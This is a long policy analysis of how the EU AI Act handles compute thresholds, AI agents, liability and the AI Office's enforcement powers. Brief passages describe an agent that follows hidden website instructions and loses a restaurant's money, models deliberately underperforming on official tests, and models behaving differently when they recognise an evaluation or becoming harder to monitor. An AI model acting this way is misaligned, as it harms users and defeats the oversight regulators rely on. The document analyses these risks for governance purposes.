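In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, which can give it much of the larger model's ability for a fraction of the compute. The recitals include the compute used to generate synthetic data but do not mention the compute used to train the larger model, so the small model could stay well below the 10^25 threshold. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines still count a smaller version of a general-purpose model as general-purpose. This partly addresses the problem when a company shrinks its own model, but it helps less when a company trains on answers collected from a rival's model.

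Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, weakens the link between compute and capability in another way. The compute it uses counts towards training compute, but can add far more capability than the same amount would in pretraining, the first stage of training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports figures that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published on 4 December 2026 for four OpenAI models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better. AECI is Anthropic's internal index of capability.

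| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four, but o3 was much more capable after reinforcement learning. A limit based on pretraining would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. The scores come from tests with different settings, so small differences mean little. But o3 also ranks well above GPT-4.5 on Ho and colleagues' separate scale, where even the small model o1-mini ranks slightly above GPT-4.5.

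Users can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies on the same problem. This computation happens after training, so it does not count towards the threshold. Two models with the same training compute can therefore pose quite different risks, depending on how well they use this extra computation and how much of it their users can afford.

### Most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP

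According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took considerably less. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another contributor to the discussion pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have taken more, since Kaplan said only "most".

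A model can be well under 10^26 and still be above 10^25, so this does not show that the EU's threshold misses any Claude model. It is a bigger problem for California and New York, whose laws on frontier developers use 10^26. Anthropic had supported that figure in California as a starting point. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said a 10^26 threshold on its own could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June 2026 the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers, the figure the EU already uses. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the advice more credible than a proposal that would mainly burden rivals.

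### How many models are above the threshold

The latest available count, from May 2026, is more than 30. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) attributes it to the research group Epoch AI but took it from another news report. A month earlier, the same website gave Epoch's count as 12 "notable" models. The lower figure may use a narrower definition, but the difference is so large that both figures are rough guides at best.

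Even a careful count would rely on outside estimates of training compute. McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated Anthropic's compute, so the count may include some models that don't belong. It may also miss models whose developers published nothing. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which should eventually be more reliable.

The number of models above the EU's training-compute threshold will almost certainly grow. In 2024 the Commission said only a handful of companies made systemic-risk models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will be above the threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that a regulator with a fixed threshold must either cope with many models or raise the threshold.

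### Finding dangerous models without the threshold

Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model below 10^25 FLOP:

- the number of parameters, and the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or related figures such as the cost, length or energy use of training;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- the model's results in benchmarks and evaluations, including its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
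- its reach in the EU market, which the annex presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

A model's reach matters because some harms grow with use. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the example of bias, which becomes a systemic risk when a model is widely used, even if its capabilities are ordinary. But measuring reach does not help identify the risk from a model that only a few criminals use, or one that its developer has not released.

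The Scientific Panel can send the Commission a qualified alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk tier. The panel must give reasons, and the Commission then decides whether to act. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. Alerts could work well for a released model that independent researchers can test, but they are less useful for an unreleased one, because the panel needs some grounds for suspicion before it can ask for more evidence.

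The third option is a capability test. Article 51 already allows for one, because compute only creates a presumption. An efficient model below 10^25 FLOP could therefore already be in the tier without a designation. Providers have no official test for determining when this is the case, but the Commission could establish one by adding benchmarks through a delegated act.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) designed such a test for the Joint Research Centre in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. It would combine scores from several general benchmarks, giving more weight to those that best reflect overall ability. A model would enter the tier if its combined score reached a level based on a reference model chosen by the authority.

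A test built on their example benchmarks, which include graduate-level science questions and short programming problems, would already need harder ones. Ho and colleagues' stitching method could help, because it lets an authority replace old benchmarks while keeping the same scale. But a developer could still train a model to do badly on the official tests, or specifically to avoid reaching the reference level. A general score is also a poor measure of a specialised danger, such as skill in designing pathogens. And a provider would learn the result only after paying for the training.

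In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded to OpenAI's proposal to base shared limits on pretraining loss. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor sole basis for a limit, because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. He would combine capability benchmarks with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, and external auditors working inside the companies. The Commission could use much of this as evidence for a designation, but it would not produce a single number.

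### A higher number or a different measure

In January 2025, France asked for a new threshold, criteria and indicators by August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a way for providers to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. In April 2026, it had still not committed to a change (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

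The best argument for a higher compute threshold is the AI Office's workload. If 200 models are in the tier, the Office's experts will spend much of their time on models that pose no unusual danger. A higher threshold would also be simple, and developers could still tell before training whether they would be covered.

Anthropic's disclosure makes raising the threshold to 10^26 much riskier than it looked in 2025. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would lose the presumption of systemic risk, including some that led the field. The Commission would then have to designate them one at a time, or use a test it does not yet have to prove that they belong in the systemic-risk tier. A moderate increase, to 2×10^25 or 3×10^25, would be less dangerous, but the number of models above the new threshold would soon start growing again.

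Replacing compute with a different measure would address the cause of the problem, but it would also remove the only warning the Commission gets before a model exists. It would be better to keep 10^25 as the threshold for notifying the Commission and use capability tests to decide which models should join or leave the tier. A model that scored near the frontier would belong in the tier however little compute its training took, while a provider whose model scored far below the frontier could leave quickly, which would give French and German companies much of what they want.

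The Commission can do this with its existing powers. The Act already lets providers contest the presumption, so new guidelines could set out which test results are enough to rebut it, and a delegated act could add the benchmarks. Developers of efficient models could not then know before training whether they would face Article 55's duties. The Commission could reduce that uncertainty by publishing the reference score in advance and changing it only at fixed intervals.

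## Whether rules written for models can cover AI agents

Compute thresholds and most benchmarks measure a model on its own. Companies increasingly put models inside AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card. An agent's abilities depend on those tools as well as on the model, and the company that trained the model may not control the tools. The AI Act has some rules for models and others for the systems that companies build on them, but no separate category for agents.

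### Models, systems and agents

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. An agent easily fits this definition, while the model inside it is only a component of that system.

The duties for an AI system depend mostly on its intended purpose, the use its provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. An agent that can do almost any office task has no single purpose, and its user can give it a new one with every instruction.

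The law firm Hogan Lovells distinguishes AI agents from chatbots, which mostly hold conversations, and from virtual assistants, which connect people to other services. Agents can decide and act, and they keep working after the first instruction. The firm finds that EU digital rules cover agents only in part, and argues that the legal analysis should depend on what a service does in practice.

Responsibility for an agent is also divided between companies. One company trains the model, another adds tools and memory, and a third gives the agent its tasks and access to its accounts. Adding a tool, such as a connection to a bank account, uses no training compute, so a company that only adds tools does not become a model provider under the Commission's one-third rule, however much the tools extend what the model can do.

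### A purchasing agent that loses money

Suppose a software firm with twelve employees builds an agent that buys supplies for restaurants. The firm uses a systemic-risk model from a large American developer. A restaurant gives the agent access to its email and a company card. The agent visits a website containing hidden instructions, follows them, and spends €40,000 on kitchen equipment that never arrives.

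| Company | Role under the Act | Main duties | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Articles 53 and 55 | AI Office |
| Software firm | Provider of an AI system | Disclose that the agent is AI; support staff's understanding of AI; avoid banned practices | National authority |
| Restaurant | Deployer, a professional user of a system | Support staff's understanding of AI; avoid banned practices | National authority |

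These duties would probably not have prevented the loss. The information that the developer must give the software firm under Article 53 might mention the model's weakness against hidden instructions. Article 55 concerns large-scale harm, which does not include one restaurant's loss. The software firm must make sure that the agent identifies itself as AI when it writes to a supplier, unless it is obvious that the agent is AI. The firm does not have to limit the agent's spending, record its actions or make it ask a person to confirm large orders.

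The firm would have stronger duties if the agent were high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and protect the system against attackers. But ordinary purchasing is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### How the agent could become high-risk

In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Under the draft, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses, according to Mondaq. The software firm could therefore face the high-risk rules if it advertised its agent as an assistant for any office task, because a restaurant could use it to choose between job applicants.

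The firm could try to avoid this by ruling out such uses in its instructions. If the restaurant used the agent for hiring anyway, Article 25 could make the restaurant the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider normally has to cooperate with the new one and hand over documentation, but it is exempt if it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The restaurant would then be responsible for a system it did not build, without a right to the documents it needs. This arrangement makes more sense for a company that deliberately redesigns a product than for a restaurant owner who types a new instruction.

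An agent could also enter a high-risk area during ordinary work. The draft guidelines interpret "employment" broadly, to include work without a formal contract. If the restaurant asks its agent to find someone for regular kitchen shifts, and the agent ranks self-employed cooks, it is doing something close to recruitment. The Act exempts some systems that only perform preparatory tasks, but the draft does not count a specific recommendation or evaluation as preparatory.

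If the agent were high-risk, the software firm would need written agreements with its other suppliers as well as with the model's developer. The European Union's amendment exempts suppliers that publish tools, other than general-purpose models, under a free and open-source licence. An agent might use free software to control a browser or connect to other programs, and the firm would have to check that software without any promised help from its makers.

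### Which authority supervises an agent

The 2026 amendment makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of two kinds of AI system:

- systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on a model from another company in the same corporate group;
- systems that are themselves very large online platforms or search engines under the Digital Services Act, or that form part of one.

The first group has several exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for AI related to critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and products covered by EU safety law. They also remain responsible for certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. The amendment does not list these exceptions for the second group.

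If the American developer sold its own purchasing agent, the AI Office would supervise it. A national authority would supervise the software firm's agent, even if both agents used the same model and did the same work. If a very large online marketplace built the firm's agent into its website, the AI Office would supervise the firm instead. The amendment does not specify what happens when an agent combines models from different companies, such as an expensive one for planning and a cheaper one for reading web pages.

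A developer's customers usually stay under national supervision. If the restaurant used the American developer's agent, the AI Office would be responsible for supervising the developer's conduct and a national authority for supervising the restaurant's. A national authority that suspected the developer of breaking the rules could ask the AI Office to act, and the Office would have to say within four months whether it intended to do so.

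This arrangement makes sense for large developers, because officials who know a model can also examine the products its developer builds on it. It works less well for agents from smaller companies, because national authorities must understand products whose behaviour depends on models they do not supervise. Authorities in different countries could also treat similar agents differently.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

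On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, the first such decision for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). It must assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish a register of its advertisements.

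Lena-Maria Böswald of the Berlin think tank interface said the decision set a precedent and that the new duties would probably go beyond those of the AI Act, according to taz's *Gesetz über digitale Dienste*. They do go further on outside scrutiny, since the AI Act gives independent researchers no comparable right to data. But the two laws mostly cover different matters. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* explains that the AI Act governs areas such as model development and risk management, while the Digital Services Act covers how a service distributes information and affects society.

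The laws also use "systemic risk" differently. Karathanasis explains in *The Regulatory Interplay Between the AI Act and the DSA* that the AI Act links the risk to a model's capabilities and spread through the value chain, while the Digital Services Act links it to the platform. The AI Act therefore mainly covers a model that could help someone design a pathogen, and the Digital Services Act mainly covers a chatbot that gives millions of voters the wrong election date.

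The AI Act does little to clarify how the laws fit together, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). The 2026 amendment helps somewhat by setting an order for AI systems inside very large platforms or search engines. The risk assessment and audit under the Digital Services Act come first, and the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. However, a recital lets officials use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The Commission could therefore hold evidence about an agent that isn't available to the AI Office.

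The designation may also leave out most of what people do with ChatGPT. It should cover a request for the names of candidates in a local election but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for, according to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of Parliament who helped negotiate the Digital Services Act, said the law's strictest duties did not cover risks from the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependency.

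The Commission could have called ChatGPT a very large platform instead, but platforms enjoy some protection from liability because they host other people's content, while ChatGPT writes its own answers. The label also fits poorly because a platform makes its users' content public, and ChatGPT does not publish users' prompts. Verfassungsblog attributes this last point to Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*.

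Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest another way to cover the chat function. OpenAI must assess risks from systems related to its search engine, and they think the chat function could be one. Vergnolle (2026) makes a similar argument in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok, although the chatbot was built into the platform. If the Commission decides that X should have assessed Grok, OpenAI will find it harder to leave the rest of ChatGPT out of its own risk assessments.

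The same argument would matter for agents. Finding a printer online is a search, but ordering it probably is not, so a shopping agent inside ChatGPT might be covered only as a related system. The software firm's agent would not be covered, because ChatGPT's status does not automatically extend to products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. In March, before the designation, Kaun (2026) argued in *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks* that chatbots fell into a gap between a law for models and a law for platforms. Most agents are still in that gap.

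### Who pays when an agent causes damage

The restaurant could not recover its €40,000 under any of these rules. Authorities can fine companies under both laws, but victims do not receive the money. The restaurant could sue the software firm for breach of contract, although the contract may limit the firm's liability. Otherwise it would have to rely on national law, and would usually have to prove that the firm or the developer had been careless and that this caused the loss. Much of the evidence would be in those companies' records.

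The Commission proposed an AI liability directive in September 2022 to make such cases easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement. The directive would have given the restaurant limited help. Its disclosure rule did not cover ordinary systems, and the presumption would have applied to them only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

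The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by an agent has to show that it was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. Manufacturers are also responsible for defects in updates they control.

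The directive is much less generous about the kinds of damage it covers:

| Damage caused by a defective agent | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a private person's property | Yes |
| Loss of files that a person does not use for work | Yes |
| Money lost on a bad purchase or booking, with no other damage | No |
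| Damage to property used only for business | No |
| Discrimination or a breach of privacy in itself | No |

The restaurant's loss is purely financial, so the directive does not cover it. If the restaurant is a company, it cannot claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. This is a serious limitation for agents, since many will handle payments, bookings and business data.

Some members of Parliament want to add liability to the AI Act. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the withdrawn proposal, and Brando Benifei have both criticized the present gap. The benefit of such an amendment would depend on its design. If courts presumed fault whenever a company had broken the Act, the restaurant would gain little, because the Act places so few duties on the makers of ordinary agents.

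Strict liability, under which a company pays for damage even if it was careful, would help more. In 2020 Parliament proposed this for operators of high-risk AI, together with compulsory insurance. For ordinary agents, insurers would have little experience to base prices on, and the premiums would burden a firm with twelve employees more than a large developer. One solution would be to make the model's developer share the cost when a flaw in the model caused the damage, but victims should not have to work out which company was responsible before they are paid.

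### Guidance or new rules for agents

The AI Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together business and civil society, may advise the Commission on agents. At its meeting on 16 November, small groups discussed agents or AI companions as possible subjects for its advice, according to Uuk. The Forum elected one co-chair from a civil-society organisation and one from an AI company. Its advice would not bind the Commission, but agreement between business and civil society would be useful evidence that a proposal was workable.

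The Commission could use its guidelines on high-risk systems to settle whether a warning in the instructions is enough to exclude high-risk uses, or whether the provider must also make the agent refuse them. It could also explain when a new tool changes an agent so much that its provider has to assess it again. As part of the 2027 review of the Code, developers could be asked to test systemic-risk models with the tools that agents commonly use, which would give companies further down the chain better information.

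The Commission is also consulting until 15 January 2027 on a template that some users of high-risk systems will need for assessing effects on fundamental rights. These users must update their assessments when relevant circumstances change. The template could count new tools and permissions as such changes. An assessment of an agent that only reads documents would then no longer be valid once the agent could send decisions to applicants.

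Small firms may need practical help as well. The amendment allows the AI Office to set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new systems under supervision, and gives smaller companies priority. But this sandbox is only for systems that the AI Office supervises, so a small firm that builds an agent on someone else's model will usually have to use a national sandbox. Member states have until August 2027 to get theirs running.

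Guidance cannot make the software firm limit its agent's spending or record the agent's actions, because no article requires either for ordinary systems. The Commission could not add these duties by delegated act either, since purchasing does not fall under any area on the high-risk list. New duties would require a new law, and lawmakers would have to define "agent". A definition based on autonomy could cover any chatbot that searches the web before answering.

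It would be better to base the duties on what a system can do without asking a person first, such as spending money, signing contracts, deleting files or running code on other people's computers. For these actions, the law could require a log, limits the customer can set and a reliable way to stop the system. The same rules would then apply whether a product is called an assistant or an agent. They would also cost small firms much less than the full set of high-risk duties.

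Lawmakers have reason to wait before writing such duties, because the high-risk rules do not start until December 2027 and guidance may solve more of the problem than now seems likely. They have less reason to wait on liability, because guidance cannot give the restaurant a right to compensation and better testing will not prevent every loss.

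## Whether the AI Office can check companies' claims and act on them

Most of what the AI Office knows about a general-purpose model comes from the company that made it, which tests the model, decides whether the risks are acceptable and writes the report. Since August 2026 the Office has had the power to check these reports itself, but its safety team has only 38 people to do so.

### The powers, from information request to fine

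| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate the model itself | The provider's information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request compliance, risk mitigation, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
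| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach was intentional or negligent, and the provider has had a hearing |

The AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can then demand access to the model, including the source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, extends this access to the model's parameters and the servers that host it. Officials can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have. Officials can also make the provider switch off logs of their activity, which helps keep their tests secret.

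The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request risk mitigation only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It sets no such condition for withdrawal or recall, although a court would expect stronger reasons for these more severe measures. If a provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding instead of taking the case further.

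The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider for breaking the Act, withholding or misstating information, refusing access or ignoring a requested measure. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives a lower maximum of 1 percent of turnover for withholding information or access, but the article sets the same maximum for all four violations. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet, 3 percent of its turnover, would be more than €9 billion. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

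The Office has stronger investigative powers over some products than over the models inside them. According to Mondaq, it can inspect a company's premises and interview people when it investigates an AI system under its exclusive supervision, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. The articles on models let the Office request documents and access to the model, but they don't provide for inspections of premises. If the problem is how a company trained or tested a model, the Office may have to rely on the records the company chooses to produce.

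### Whether the Commission can keep a model off the market

News reports disagree about the Commission's strongest power. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission could evaluate models before release and restrict access to the market. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) also said that the EU could cut companies off from its market. However, Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* notes that the Act does not require a government review before launch.

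A provider doesn't need permission to release a model. Article 93 allows the Commission to "request" that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying in September that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, but Article 93 doesn't allow officials to do this themselves.

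Under the procedural regulation, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens a case, including one that prevents a provider from making a model available on the EU market. There must be evidence that the provider has probably broken the Act, and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission has no general power to hold back every new model until it has finished checking it.

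A company could challenge such an interim order because neither of the two articles under which the Commission adopted the regulation mentions interim measures. Those articles let the Commission set detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards. By contrast, lawmakers wrote this power into the Digital Services Act itself. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim order as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission would have a stronger legal basis for one if it also sent a request under Article 93. If the model were still unreleased, the provider could argue that the Act did not yet cover it.

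### What an order could do against a downloadable model

An order would work best against a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can block European users. It would be much less effective once the developer had published the model's parameters. Italy banned the DeepSeek app within 72 hours, but people could still download the model from sites such as Hugging Face, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026).

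A request under Article 93 goes to the provider, not to every site that holds a copy. A cooperative provider could delete its download page and stop offering the model as an online service. Many European businesses would probably stop building on a model the Commission had declared unsafe, but a criminal who already had a copy could keep using it. If the provider had no staff or assets in the EU, the Commission might also struggle to collect a fine.

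CEPS wants the EU to give platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face their own obligations, because many people get models there. That would make a withdrawn model harder to find, though copies would still circulate through other sites and file-sharing networks. An order from the Commission could fully contain an open model only if it came before the developer published the model, when the Commission's legal position is weakest.

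### The first requests

By May 2026 the Commission had met with Anthropic several times but still had no access to Mythos. A spokesperson said the Commission would make sure to get access, if needed, once its powers began in August, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a formal evaluation of any model.

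The AI Office began with information requests instead. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had been sent them. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives Saturday 29 August, which must be too late given Borak's report. Mondaq's date may be later because Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, as reported in *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (Boursorama, 2026).

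The requests were of two kinds:

- Safety and security: how providers protect their models, use independent external evaluators and monitor models already on the market.
- Transparency and copyright: how providers comply with EU copyright rules, and a detailed summary of their training data.

According to Mondaq, the copyright requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Regnier gave a similar figure for both kinds of request combined, so the exact split is unclear. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission has not named them, although Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

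Mätzler reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information". Companies do not have to answer a simple request about an AI system under the Office's exclusive supervision. But the title should not reassure model providers, because Article 101 allows fines for not complying with a request under Article 91.

The Commission still uses informal contact with providers alongside formal requests. It calls these technical discussions a "first tool of choice" and expects to intensify them, according to its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Such talks can solve a problem in weeks, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company changed anything.

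### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express. The AI Office later sent both companies information requests because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to an October Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). These requests may have been part of the August round, since Virkkunen said they covered the same subjects.

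In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

Developers supervise their models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write out while they work. If this reasoning no longer reliably shows what a model is doing, or if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, an honest company can report that a model is safe and be wrong. The Office would then need to know how the company reached its conclusion.

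The companies' answers could also help the Commission decide what to examine next. Outsiders can easily see when a company hasn't published a training summary, but a careless risk assessment can look like a careful one until someone examines the tests behind it.

### Who would do the checking

In July a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 people in the evaluation unit, and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI said about 35 people worked on enforcement. More than 30 models are estimated to be above the compute threshold, so the safety team has little more than one person per model.

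The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office. McNeil reported that the EU was already adding them, but Soares says they depend on the 2027 budget. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office now also has many AI systems to supervise, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains, but the 2026 amendment calls for "adequate resources" without setting a number.

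Outside experts can provide some of the missing knowledge. The Scientific Panel's 60 members include Yoshua Bengio, according to Punto Informatico. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the Office's lead scientific adviser, Verdict reports. The Commission can appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model, or choose other experts from a standing list.

Independent evaluators may be hard to find, because the people who know the most capable models best have often worked with the companies that make them. Under the European Commission's procedural rules, officials must consider an expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify the expert, which is sensible given how few people are qualified. But a company that dislikes an evaluation's result could cite the contract to challenge the result.

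Employees can tell the Office which test result to ask for, and about things that no document request would reveal. Through the whistleblower tool, engineers, contractors and compliance staff can report anonymously in any EU language and stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions, according to Help Net Security. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may notice that the model behaves differently from its documentation, and can complain through a separate channel.

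### The British comparison

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has relied on voluntary agreements with developers for access to their models. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, well over twice as many people as the AI Office's safety team had. It tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and found that the model completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70 percent of the time, according to CEPS. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to spend weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos.

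In this case the British institute, which has no legal powers, learned more than the AI Office, and sooner. Developers have a reason to cooperate with a skilled tester, who may find a flaw before an attacker does. They have less reason to volunteer a model to an office that can fine them. But voluntary access lasts only as long as the company agrees to it, and the company can attach conditions. The AI Office can now require access, so its main disadvantage is a shortage of staff with the skills to use it. Sharing methods with the British institute would help, although the Commission would still need its own evidence for a decision that could end up in court.

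### Why a company's own tests are hard to check

The final score of a safety evaluation does not show many of the tester's choices, such as which tools the model could use, how many attempts it got and how long it could reason. A model that fails to break into a network in one short attempt may succeed on the tenth, or with better software. A company under pressure to launch a product can therefore get a reassuring result without falsifying anything. Further training after the test can also make the result out of date.

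An official who reads only the report cannot spot most of these problems. November's open letter asked for the capacity to verify providers' claims, and CEPS wants the AI Office to be able to test offensive cyber capabilities itself. To do this properly, the Office would need:

- proof that the model it receives is the one on sale, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of the two sets of parameters;
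- a version without the usual refusals, to see what an attacker could get out of it;
- complete records of the provider's tests, including failed runs and results left out of the report;
- tests the provider has not seen, so that it cannot train the model to pass them;
- chip records, energy data or cloud bills to compare with the reported training compute;
- secure computers, and enough computing power to run long tests.

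The law already gives the AI Office most of the powers it needs to check companies' claims. Articles 91 and 92 cover requests for documents and access to models, and the Commission can set minimum technical requirements, such as how fast a model must run during an evaluation. The Office mainly lacks staff, equipment and experience. It does not have to repeat every test, though. If it reran a few important ones chosen at random, every provider would have to consider that its own results might be checked.

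The AI Office can realistically establish whether a company tested its model competently and reported the results honestly, but it cannot guarantee that the model is safe. No one can test a model on every task, and a model that recognises an evaluation could give misleading results to the Commission as easily as to its developer.

### What the GDPR's first years suggest

EU digital laws have often taken several years to produce large fines. The table applies the timing of earlier cases to the AI Act, counting from 2 August 2026.

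| Case | Fine | Time since the rules began to apply | Same delay under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| France against Google, GDPR | €50 million, January 2019 | 8 months | April 2027 |
| Commission against X, Digital Services Act | €120 million, December 2025 | 27 months | November 2028 |
| Ireland against Twitter, GDPR | €450,000, December 2020 | 31 months | March 2029 |
| Ireland against Meta, GDPR | €1.2 billion, May 2023 | 60 months | August 2031 |

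GDPR enforcement was slow partly because national authorities share the work. One authority usually leads a cross-border case, and the others can object to its draft decision, as several did in the Twitter case. France could fine Google quickly because it did not have to wait for a lead authority in another country. The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models because only the Commission has authority to enforce the rules for them (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*).

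The Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, and its first fine under that law took 27 months. A new law, difficult evidence and companies that can afford long court cases can delay even central enforcement. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) warned in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* that wealthy providers could contest the systemic-risk label to put off the stricter duties. The procedural rules also set no deadline for a case. The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine, and each information request restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

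The Commission could therefore fine a company in 2027 for a missing document or a false answer. A fine for an inadequate risk assessment is more likely to come in late 2028 or 2029, because the Commission would have to show what an adequate assessment looks like.

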